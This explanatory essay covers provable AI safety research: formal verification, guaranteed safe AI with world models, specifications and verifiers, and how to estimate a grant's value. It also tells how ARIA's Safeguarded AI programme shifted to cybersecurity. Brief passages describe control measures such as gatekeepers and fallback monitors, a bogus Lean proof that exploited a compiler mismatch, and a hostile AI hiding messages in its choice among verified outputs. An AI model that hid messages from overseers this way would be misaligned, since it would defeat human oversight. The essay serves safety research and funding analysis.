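# What provable safety research is worth if its guarantees never reach general AI

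## What provable safety research is and how it could fall short

Provable safety research aims to prove mathematically that an AI system, or something it produces, meets a stated safety requirement. It borrows its methods from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers use machine-checked proofs to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every case their mathematical model covers. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead, in which they and outside experts try many inputs and look for bad behaviour. Testing can expose a fault, but it doesn't show how the system behaves on untried inputs, which are nearly all possible inputs for a system that accepts arbitrary text.

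The most ambitious goal of provable safety research is a full guarantee, which is a safety assurance backed by proof for a general-purpose AI that acts in the open world. Many researchers doubt that anyone will produce one, because they doubt that anyone can describe the open world precisely enough to prove things about it. If they are right, the case for the research rests on its spillovers, the useful results that do not depend on reaching a full guarantee. The research competes for money with other safety work, including interpretability, scalable oversight and AI governance. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of neural networks to explain how a model arrives at its behaviour. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways people can keep supervising AI work that is too fast or too difficult to check directly. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and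 agreements that shape how companies and governments build and use AI.

### A proof about one small program

The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, starts with a function that computes absolute values. Given a whole number x, the function returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The programmer adds one line requiring the result y to satisfy 0 ≤ y for every input. A tester could try a million inputs and still have infinitely many left. Dafny can prove the requirement without help, and the proof needs only two cases. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise it returns x, which is zero or more. These cases cover every whole number, so the requirement always holds.

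The added line is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It is weaker than it looks, because a function that ignores its input and always returns 0 also satisfies it, and the proof is just as sound. To exclude that function, the programmer has to add that y equals either x or −x.

The proof also depends on a model of integers. Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit. Java's standard 32-bit integers go no lower than −2,147,483,648, and the positive counterpart of that number is outside their range, so the same two-branch function returns it unchanged, as a negative number. The proof is correct for Dafny's integers, but an engineer who applies it to Java has to notice the difference.

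### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Proofs about real software are usually far too long to check by eye, so people write them in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which passes every proof to a small trusted program for checking. In Lean this program is called the kernel, and it only checks proofs. The tools that search for proofs are separate, and according to Lean's reference manual, bugs in them do not threaten the soundness of the system. So the author of a proof need not be trustworthy, or human. Once the statement is correct, according to the software blog ImperialViolet (2026), only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. In practice, engineers must also update long proofs when the code changes, and checking a complicated proof can take vast amounts of memory.

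AI systems now write such proofs. The developers of Lean (2026) report that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a compressor that left the data unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a search for bugs in the converted library by an AI agent without access to the theorems. The search included more than 105 million automated trials and found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had not been verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, C++ code on which every compiled Lean program depends.

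The runtime is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it seems to. The base also includes the checker, the specification, the hardware and the assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume*, which covers the verified operating-system kernel seL4, lists several assumptions, including that the hardware works as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it.

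Users can enlarge the trusted base without noticing. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display its check marks beside a bogus proof of that theorem. The proof used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. For one operation on text, the compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's own definition, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel itself had no bug. A command that lists a proof's axioms exposes the trick, and Lean's team fixed the mismatch within five days of the report. Lean's developers classify unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, and for high-risk cases they advise checking a proof with several independently written kernels.

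Checker bugs like these attract attention, but according to the newsletter Computer Things, they are much rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. A more common problem is a specification that leaves out a property somebody cared about, which better checkers won't fix.

### The guaranteed safe AI design

The property that matters for an AI system usually concerns the world outside the program. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals, called guaranteed safe AI, that share three parts. The world model is a formal description of the environment, which engineers use to work out the consequences of an action. The safety specification states which consequences are acceptable. The verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Suppose an AI plans how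 much each power station in a grid should generate over the next hour. The world model would describe the physics of the lines and generators and the range of possible demand. The specification would forbid overloading any line, and the verifier would have to show that the plan overloads no line at any demand in that range. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has 10 to 100 full-time workers.

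A specification can also limit a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the British public research funder ARIA, gives this example:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have if the AI did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Each of the three parts has several levels. World models range from none at all, through a trained black-box simulator, to causal models that human experts have fully audited and, beyond those, models proved to follow from physical law. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three of their eleven verifier levels as strong. The lowest of those three gives a known limit on how much of the system's behaviour remains unexamined.

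Whatever its grade, the guarantee holds relative to the world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.0001, for example, that minimum is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent over 10,000. Designers can lower ε by making the model vaguer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the design, describes a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true without being exact. The verifier must then allow for every temperature below 50, so it will reject some plans that are safe.

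Dalrymple's thesis turns the three parts into a working procedure called the gatekeeper. Human experts and AI assistants write the world model and the specification together, and humans review every change. A second AI system, possibly far more capable than any person, then searches for a proof that a proposed controller meets the specification. A formally verified checker accepts or rejects the proof, and people use the controller only if its proof is accepted. Nobody has to trust the AI that searched for the proof, but the guarantee then depends on the people who review the models and specifications. Ammann makes this point central in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's rewritten thesis of May 2026, which argues that the more proofs AI produces, the more trust rests on specifications and assumptions.

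The design has a fallback in case the world model is wrong. A monitor compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and, if they diverge, hands control to a simpler backup controller. The backup can also make the proof easier. In one arrangement, the verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the AI will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover it.

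A subtler worry is that many outputs may pass the check, so a hostile AI could pick one that carries a hidden message. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, which leaves the AI only the choice to answer or decline. This would stop the AI from hiding a message in its choice of solution, but the proof would be harder. The requirement would not help with harms that the world model omits.

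Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had earlier made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it. They would therefore deploy only code that carries its own proof, on hardware that runs no other code. They would let AI write the code and the proof but never the proof checker, which takes 300 lines of Python for one proof system.

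Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which treats guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that includes testing and interpretability. It recommends defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the full guarantee fails, the 2023 view implies that humanity has no assured means of control, while the 2024 view implies that it has lost one safeguard and can use whatever the research has produced by then to strengthen the others.

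### Four ways of falling short

In the worst case, nobody ever proves anything useful about what a general AI will do. Proofs about ordinary software and hardware would still be useful, because their specifications don't have to describe the open world. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, a property that is easy to state formally but that real systems keep failing to have. Dalrymple and colleagues list geofencing, remote kill switches and verified sensors among the things that may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. Specifications would still be useful as a basis for testing and audit. A safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use, could still cite proofs about the access controls around an AI, though not about the AI's own conduct. World models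 would lose the most value, since their main purpose was to support guarantees. They could still be used in science, where Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness.

A milder failure would leave guarantees that work only in domains science already understands well. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes much of this, saying that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. Everything that survives the worst case would survive here too, along with verified controllers and the world models behind them. How much this reduces the danger from AI depends on which danger is meant. A proof about a grid controller does not constrain a general agent running elsewhere, although a well-secured grid gives that agent, or a person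 using it, less to attack. The essay also raises the hope that one workflow could yield many narrow applications and so provide wide coverage. That depends on how much work each application takes, since each needs its own world model and specification.

Guarantees might also arrive after the systems that made them necessary. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis envisaged a path of under 15 years, but by 2026 Ammann was writing that AI had advanced faster than the programme had expected. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into verifiable code may already have to be an AGI. Delay matters more for some spillovers than others. A verified library is useful as soon as somebody installs it, while a world model that takes ten years to build may miss the period for which its funders wanted it. Faster AI progress shortens the time available but also speeds up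 the writing of proofs, as the zlib conversion shows. Critics reply that modelling and specification are harder than writing proofs, and that AI may not help enough with them until it is already dangerous.

Finally, a guarantee could exist and go unused. Dalrymple listed this among the doubts his programme had to overcome, since the economy might adopt mainstream AI even if provably safe systems were available. Ammann observes that a proof is worth only as much as the set of parties willing to act on it, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than it seemed in 2024. The spillovers least exposed to this problem are those that one organisation can adopt alone. A cloud company can replace a vulnerable library without waiting for its rivals, but a proof within a safety case needs a regulator or a customer who will accept it, and a scheme for mutual verification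 between competing developers needs all of them to take part. Cost and delay are the most likely reasons for a company to refuse a gatekeeper, and they can also deter it from installing verified software, so the spillovers could go unused too.

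## Setting up an estimate of the research's value

A funder who doubts that anyone will produce a full guarantee can put a number on that doubt, and another on what the research would leave behind. Both fit into one formula:

Value = p × F + (1 − p) × the sum over spillovers of (q × c × b × r)

In this formula, p is the chance that the funded work leads to a full guarantee, and F is the value of having one. The remaining terms cover the case in which no full guarantee arrives. For each spillover, q is the chance that researchers produce it and somebody adopts it, and b is the benefit if they do. The counterfactual share, c, is the fraction of that benefit that would not have happened without the funding. The weight r reflects how much the funder cares about that kind of benefit. A government might count the full benefit of secure software, while a foundation that exists to prevent AI catastrophes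 might count a tenth of it.

Suppose a foundation is considering a grant for a research programme that would not otherwise exist. It gives the programme a 2 per cent chance of reaching a full guarantee, which it values at 1,000 units. A unit is any fixed amount of good that the foundation uses to compare grants. These numbers and all later ones in units are illustrative. The foundation expects three spillovers and gives each full weight.

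| Spillover | q | c | b | r | q × c × b × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software | 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Specifications | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 |
| World models | 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 | 1 | 2.7 |

The spillovers sum to 19.7 units, and multiplying by the 98 per cent chance of failure gives 19.3. The full guarantee adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the total is 39.3 units, about half of it from spillovers. If the grant costs $10 million, the foundation gets about 3.9 units per million dollars, which it can compare with its other options. A funder who rules out a full guarantee sets p to zero and values the same grant at 19.7 units.

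### The inputs that matter most

Doubling F raises the total to 59.3, and doubling p raises it to 58.9. Doubling any one input for secure software, where that is possible, gives only 51.1. But some inputs are much more uncertain than others, so it is more useful to vary each input across the range that reasonable people might defend.

| Input | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
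| p | 0.001 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 117.7 |
| F | 500 | 29.3 | 2,000 | 59.3 |
| c for secure software | 0.05 | 30.5 | 0.5 | 56.9 |
| q for specifications | 0.2 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 42.2 |
| b for world models | 5 | 37.5 | 50 | 45.5 |

The chance of a full guarantee affects the total most and has the least evidence behind it. If a funder sets it to zero, secure software supplies 12 of the remaining 19.7 units. The counterfactual share of secure software, c, then matters most, because it could be five times as high as in the example, while q could not double.

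Changing one input at a time can mislead, because several inputs may depend on the same assumption. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on back-of-the-envelope estimates like this one, recommends asking which worldviews would push several inputs in the same direction. For instance, faster AI progress could make verified software more likely to appear, but also more likely to appear without the grant. If q for secure software rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while c falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the software's contribution drops from 12 units to 4.5. The essay also warns that errors multiply when an estimate is a product of many guesses, as this one is.

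### What would happen anyway

To set c, a funder needs to estimate what would happen without the grant. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, officials compare every proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. They keep that option on the shortlist even if it fails to meet the proposal's objectives.

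Under business as usual, somebody else usually does the work eventually. *Energy Research at DOE* (National Research Council, 2001), which looked back at two decades of research by the US Department of Energy, generally assumed that a successful programme had brought a technology to market five years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. The same reasoning can produce the 0.2 in the example. If a verified library would be useful for the next 25 years, and another group would have written it five years from now, the grant is responsible for 5 of the 25 years. If AI tools cut that lead to one year, c falls to 0.04 and the value of the whole grant falls to 29.9 units.

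The benefit b also needs a baseline. The National Research Council compared each technology with the next-best alternative instead of the average one, so a new kind of coal plant had to beat a state-of-the-art coal or gas plant. A verified library should likewise be compared with the best library its users could otherwise install, perhaps a well-tested one in a programming language that already rules out most memory faults. Comparing it with the average old library would count improvements that users could get without the proof.

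### The value of the next dollar

A funder deciding on a new grant needs to know the research's marginal value, which is what one more dollar would add. This can be low even in a field with an excellent record. Physics Today's *Energy research report* gives the council's figures for energy efficiency: about $7 billion spent over 22 years and about $30 billion saved. That is an average of roughly four dollars saved per dollar spent, but a funder can't work out from it how much one more dollar would have saved.

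The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a common way to estimate marginal value. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the organisation that became the funder Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it formal definitions in late 2014:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
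- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar. In the formula for provable safety research, F, b and r belong to importance, while p and q belong mostly to tractability. Neglectedness partly stands in for c, since someone else is less likely to solve a problem soon if few people work on it.

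Cotton-Barratt derived nearly the same three factors from a model of research problems of unknown difficulty. In the model, every doubling of total spending has the same chance of solving the problem, up to some limit. If z is the total spent so far and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y, the next dollar has a k/z chance of solving the problem, where k = p ÷ ln(y/z). For a field of separate problems, Cotton-Barratt also treats benefits as growing roughly with the logarithm of resources.

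This greatly changes the result of the example, where the grant paid for an entire programme. Suppose the grant instead adds a tenth to what a field has already spent, and the chance of a full guarantee would reach 2 per cent only after total spending had grown a hundredfold. Then k is 0.02 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.0043, and the grant raises the chance by about 0.0004. Its contribution through the full guarantee falls from 20 units to 0.4. In the spillover terms, q should likewise be the chance that the grant adds.

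Cotton-Barratt applied a simple version of the model to nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time resources have increased a hundredfold. By this estimate, each extra dollar is worth about $22 to society. The result is not very sensitive to the hundredfold guess, which enters through a logarithm. Some people conclude that tractability hardly varies between problems. Cotton-Barratt makes an exception for problems that may be impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, where the tiny chance of success outweighs every other factor. A full guarantee for general AI may be another exception, but secure software is not, since engineers have already verified some.

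In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability on five-point scales. Tractability meant whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Formal verification of AI systems ranked 54th of 76 areas by average importance times average tractability, scoring 11.8 out of 25. Verifiable and robust AI architectures, the category that includes guaranteed safe AI, came 45th with 13.06, and its raters disagreed more than those of any other area.

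These rankings are weak evidence against funding the spillovers. The experts rated each area's importance on the assumption that researchers had resolved its core challenges and put the solutions to use. Their ratings are therefore close to estimates of F, and they leave out what a failed attempt would leave behind. The samples were also small, with 11 or 12 people rating each of the two areas and three or four rating the area that came first. The tractability scores are more useful to a sceptical funder, because they at least concern an extra grant.

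Low spending doesn't prove that more funding would be good value either. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that other funders may have stayed away from a problem because they know something about its importance or tractability. In this field, they may have judged p correctly.

### Time, options and information

A benefit that arrives later is usually worth less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a standard rate of 3.5 per cent a year above inflation, at which a benefit 20 years away counts for about half as much as one today. For AI, the choice of time horizon can matter far more than the discount rate. A funder who cares only about the next five years would give no weight to a spillover that arrives in year six, while discounting alone would reduce its value by only about a fifth.

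Research can be valuable before anyone wants to use its results. The National Research Council separated realised benefits, which come from finished and commercially viable technology, from options benefits, which come from finished technology that might become viable if conditions changed. Its committee thought a process for turning coal into liquid fuel might have option value, because it was ready for use if oil prices rose far enough and stayed there. Magnetohydrodynamics, a method of generating power, might have none, because the department had ended that programme before the technology was complete. The committee still counted the knowledge gained in such cases as a benefit, but found it the hardest kind to measure. By this standard, a working gatekeeper for power grids has option value even if no operator will buy it, while a half-built world model adds only to knowledge.

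A small grant can also pay for a pilot study that helps the foundation decide whether to make a larger one. Suppose the foundation could instead fund a rival project worth 45 units, compared with 39.3 for the provable safety programme. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that p is 0.1 and an 80 per cent chance that p is zero, which averages 0.02. A pilot study would reveal which is true. If p is 0.1, the programme is worth 117.7 units and the foundation funds it. Otherwise it funds the rival. The expected value with the pilot is 0.2 × 117.7 + 0.8 × 45, or about 59.5 units, compared with 45 for funding the rival without it. The pilot is therefore worth about 14.5 units before subtracting its cost and any loss from waiting.

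Real pilots are less decisive. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a problem-solver who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Only effort on good approaches can succeed, at a rate that depends on how hard the problem is. A year without success could mean that the approach is bad, or that it is good but the problem is hard. A funder who would draw the same conclusion from any result should not pay for the pilot. A funder who is already certain that a full guarantee is impossible cannot count the option of reaching one toward the pilot's value, though the pilot might still show whether anyone will adopt the spillovers.

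Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also argue more broadly for a portfolio of research. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of research that offers the best feasible safety techniques at whatever stage AI has reached. That is a good reason to fund several approaches, but it does not settle how much each should get. A grant's value within a portfolio is what it adds to the rest, which depends partly on whether the safeguards it funds would fail at the same time as the others.

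### Common errors

A funder can easily count one benefit twice. Researchers who verify a library must first write its specification, so a funder might enter the same benefit under both secure software and specifications. If half of the 20 units for specifications come from libraries already in the secure software row, the grant's total should be 36.9 instead of 39.3. The same problem arises when a verified component later appears in a safety case. A funder could also double-count spillovers that would accompany a full guarantee. Those spillovers belong in F, because the rest of the formula counts spillovers only when the full guarantee fails.

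A much larger mistake is to credit AI safety money with everything that formal methods achieve. Defence agencies, universities and software companies funded such work long before AI safety funders did, and they still do. Setting c to 1 for secure software, which assumes that nobody else would ever produce any, raises the grant's value from 39.3 to 86.3 units. The National Research Council guarded against a similar mistake by excluding unintended improvements to unrelated technologies from its economic benefits, unless a line of research was much more likely than others to produce them. Even then, it would count only the excess.

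A problem's boundaries can also shift within a single estimate. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes people who define a problem broadly when they judge its importance and narrowly when they add up its funding. Provable safety research would look both very important and neglected if an estimate included the benefits of secure software everywhere but counted only the few dozen people who work on guaranteed safe AI.

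Comparing rival fields is unfair if the comparison uses a best-case estimate for one and an average estimate for the other. With p at 0.1, the example grant easily beats the rival worth 45 units, but the rival's supporters could pick an optimistic number too. A difference in age can also make a comparison unfair. The National Research Council noted that a programme on lighting components from around 1980 had earned large returns by 2000, while a car programme from the 1990s had not yet had time to earn any. Formal verification has decades of results, while some of its competitors are only a few years old.

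### Suspicious convergence

Another reason to doubt the spillover argument is that many people who now praise the spillovers first supported the research because they hoped for a full guarantee. If they lose that hope and then find that the same projects are also the best way to secure software or advance science, the coincidence needs explaining. This worry is called suspicious convergence. Among 20 possible grants, if scores on two goals are unrelated, the best grant for one goal has a 1 in 20 chance of being the best for the other. The chance is higher if the goals are related, but the best grant for one will still often be worse for the other than something chosen directly for it.

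The doubt came up in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where a critic welcomed better software security but wrote that “it's not really an AI safety agenda”, later adding that it could be part of one. Others replied that AI companies are nowhere near able to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so security and safety cannot be separated. That reply is a sound reason to give secure software a positive r, but it does not show that proofs are the best way to protect models from theft, or that a programme built around world models is the best way to get proofs.

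A biased person can be right, so suspicion does not refute the case for the grant. A useful test is whether the plan changes when the reason for it does. In the example, world models account for only 2.7 of the 19.7 units that remain once p is zero, so a funder who has given up on the full guarantee should probably move money from world models to secure software and specifications. They should also compare the programme with ordinary security grants, which aim directly at the same benefit. Keeping every project at its old size would suggest that the hope of a full guarantee is still driving the decision. The claim that the research is good for several purposes is much easier to defend than the claim that it is the best for each.

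## How ARIA changed the aims of its Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had to reassess its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme partway through. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it cancelled an £18 million machine learning grant, moved its planned demonstrations from fields like power grids to cybersecurity, and stopped relying on an international agreement about gatekeepers. ARIA gave a different reason for each change, and none was that anyone had shown guarantees to be impossible.

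### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing or supply chains. An AI system with proven limits on risk would have to outperform existing operations, in an application worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. ARIA likened the guarantees it hoped for to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. If guaranteed systems were profitable as well as safe, the main players in AI might agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers.

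Dalrymple based this hope on a simplified game-theoretic model. Each player decides whether to commit to a long period in which it uses superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Commitment by everyone could be a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, but only under certain conditions. Dalrymple aimed for a period of less than 15 years, with economic benefits during it of more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could yield. The safety argument therefore depended on the demonstrations making money.

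Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. Some critics held that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, so one group would build languages and software for doing it. Others held that a provably safe system could not compete, so a machine learning team would train a controller that outperformed uncertified ones. Others doubted that anyone would use such systems, so a third group would put one into service. Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, so spillovers were part of the case from the start.

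ARIA split some of the money among 22 theory projects. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that three of them received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, and that nine more teams were preparing applications by April 2025. ARIA planned to give all the machine learning money, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit organisation. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Dalrymple wanted the machine learning work done under tight security because success would also make AI easier to misuse.

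### Cancelling the machine learning grant

ARIA stopped the £18 million call close to its deadline. Dalrymple explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same thing in its tests, and the pattern held over four or five models in a row. He now expected many of the abilities the grant would pay for to arrive soon by default.

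Dalrymple told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. He had not realised that he could still abandon it. When the technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped at once, Dalrymple quickly agreed to stop. ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

That forecast lowers the grant's counterfactual share, to zero if general-purpose models reach the required level before the new team does.

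For proofs about software, the forecast has held up well. ARIA's later call for cybersecurity proposals cites a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny but only 27 per cent of those in Lean. In 2026, a general-purpose AI also produced the verified zlib conversion. Almost exactly a year after the interview, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) described a proof that engineers had produced with the company's own AlphaProof Code system.

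But the cancelled team would also have adapted AI to help scientists write world models, and developed a way of training controllers so that a verifier could certify them. Success at proving software correct is weaker evidence that these abilities will also arrive by default, because companies have an obvious use for correct code and the market for certifiable grid controllers is much smaller.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

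ARIA then reviewed the applications and dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end. The explanation on its programme page is mainly about who can access dangerous AI. The projects were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way of giving customers access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. But a gatekeeper doesn't protect against people who can use an equally dangerous model without one, and ARIA now considered its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available to be falsified.

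Dalrymple had already suggested a different demonstration in the November interview: a formally verified firewall for connections between two points over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A firewall's specification mainly concerns which messages may pass, so nobody has to model the physics of the grid behind it. Dalrymple also argued that the programme needed results sooner because AI was changing society sooner. Feedback, he added, comes much faster in information technology.

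HACMS, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, had already used formal methods to secure vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Her arrival may have made cybersecurity an easier choice, although Dalrymple's arguments for it do not depend on her.

Dalrymple later became technical advisor, and Ammann replaced him as programme director. According to ARIA, she had worked on the programme since before it began and had effectively been running it with him. The change of director therefore seems unlikely to have been a rejection of the original plan. The teams building tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives.

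### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann begins the new thesis with the practical problem that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. She moved the £18 million to tooling, where teams are building an open-source toolkit for producing formal models, specifications and proofs. Existing proof software was designed for people, but the new toolkit would let many AI agents work on the same body of proofs in parallel. It would also show human reviewers the specifications and assumptions that most need their attention.

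Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so she replaces that goal with societal resilience, meaning that infrastructure and institutions can better withstand attacks and failures. The idea was already in the 2024 thesis, where Dalrymple proposed using guaranteed systems to defend humanity against rogue AIs. The new version requires much less cooperation, because organisations can install verified components one at a time.

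Ammann describes three routes to impact. The most measurable is the direct one, in which the programme's own teams build verified systems that real users can compare with their existing ones. The toolkit could also lower the cost of verification for researchers and companies elsewhere, and she expects the most important applications to come from them after the programme concludes at the end of 2027. Finally, working examples could change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable. This last route is what remains of the original plan to build a consensus.

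A funder would struggle to credit ARIA with much of the benefit from the two indirect routes, since AI companies are also making verification cheaper. Both routes also depend on someone maintaining the toolkit after 2027. Ammann's open questions include whether anyone will do so and whether leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, which matters because how much AI can help with formal methods depends on how reliable it is. ARIA had allocated all the tooling money by May 2026, so it will have little left to redirect if the answers turn out badly.

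### What ARIA is buying now

The cybersecurity call opened on 20 May 2026 with £20 million. The main published amounts for the programme are as follows.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | £59m | Total unchanged by the pivot |
| Machine learning team | £18m | Cancelled, money moved to tooling |
| Cybersecurity call | £20m | Open on a rolling basis |
| Each blue team | £2.5m to £3.5m | Builds and verifies software |
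| Red team | £2m to £3m | Attacks what the blue teams build |

Each blue team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks the result for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the attacks and chooses its next target with ARIA. One suggested target is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to machines remotely, facing an attacker who can send it any bytes. Another suggested target is software that decides which devices may join a private network and what they can reach, which is close in purpose to Dalrymple's firewall.

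ARIA's terms address the risk that a correct proof is never used to protect anyone. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. They keep ownership of the software, but if they have taken no steps towards selling or deploying it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require them to release it openly. ARIA also ruled out proposals with no plausible path to deployment.

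ARIA had planned to pay for specialised models, but its budget now goes largely towards using other people's general ones. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each cycle. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost a team up to £1.6 million, around half its grant.

To justify the call, ARIA estimates that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It starts from worldwide losses of several trillion and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of them to attacks on code rather than methods such as phishing. The estimate is for solving the whole problem, but a handful of verified components would prevent an unknown and probably small share of the losses, and someone might have built them anyway.

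By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, which ranged from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams that started on 1 September would not have finished their first cycle until late October, and ARIA's October account of the projects includes no red-team results. The funding call was still open in December, although ARIA may make no awards in a given round. The older theory projects, which are meant to produce a common language for writing world models and specifications, are winding down at different times. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed at least seven of the 22 as closed and at least 11 as active.

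### Retreat or repricing

A sceptic could say that ARIA settled for the programme's side benefits. It gave up on timely agreement about gatekeepers, dropped the funding call that would have tested them in physical systems, and started paying for secure software, which governments have funded for decades. Another reading is that the goal was still sound but faster AI progress changed which parts of it were worth funding. ARIA prefers this reading and says its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged". Any funder might say that about its own programme, so the changes in ARIA's spending are better evidence than its statement.

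ARIA's decision to move the £18 million to tools for checking proofs and reviewing specifications fits the second account, because those tools matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce. ARIA also kept funding a language that can describe neural controllers and uncertain physical environments, which it would have had little reason to do if it had given up on guarantees.

The move to cybersecurity looks more like a retreat. Faster AI progress caused it too, but by making a successful demonstration less likely to lead to a safer world. In the funder's formula, that lowers p, the chance of a full guarantee, even if the mathematics is as likely to work as before. For illustration, the 2 per cent in the earlier example could be the product of a 10 per cent chance that the technology works and a 20 per cent chance that enough developers then adopt it. If the chance of adoption drops to 5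 per cent, p falls to 0.5 per cent and the grant's value falls from 39.3 units to 24.6.

ARIA's decisions are therefore poor evidence either way about whether full guarantees are technically possible. It cancelled the machine learning work before anyone could train the certified controller, and the second round of physical applications before anyone could test one in service. As a result, two of Dalrymple's three objections have not had the test he designed for them.

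The toolkit deserves more suspicion than the cybersecurity projects. It got more money after its original purpose became less likely to be achieved, and ARIA now justifies it partly by its use in securing software, for which engineers already have Lean, Dafny and other tools. ARIA expects the blue teams to work with several different proof systems, so all eight projects could succeed without showing that the new toolkit was needed.

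### How to redirect a programme

Other funders can draw a procedure from what ARIA did well and what it left late. As a first step, before spending any money, a funder writes beside each budget line the outside development that would make that spending pointless. Dalrymple's three objections all concerned whether guaranteed systems could be specified, built and adopted. They left out the developments that changed the programme, which were general-purpose AI acquiring the same skills first and dangerous models becoming openly available.

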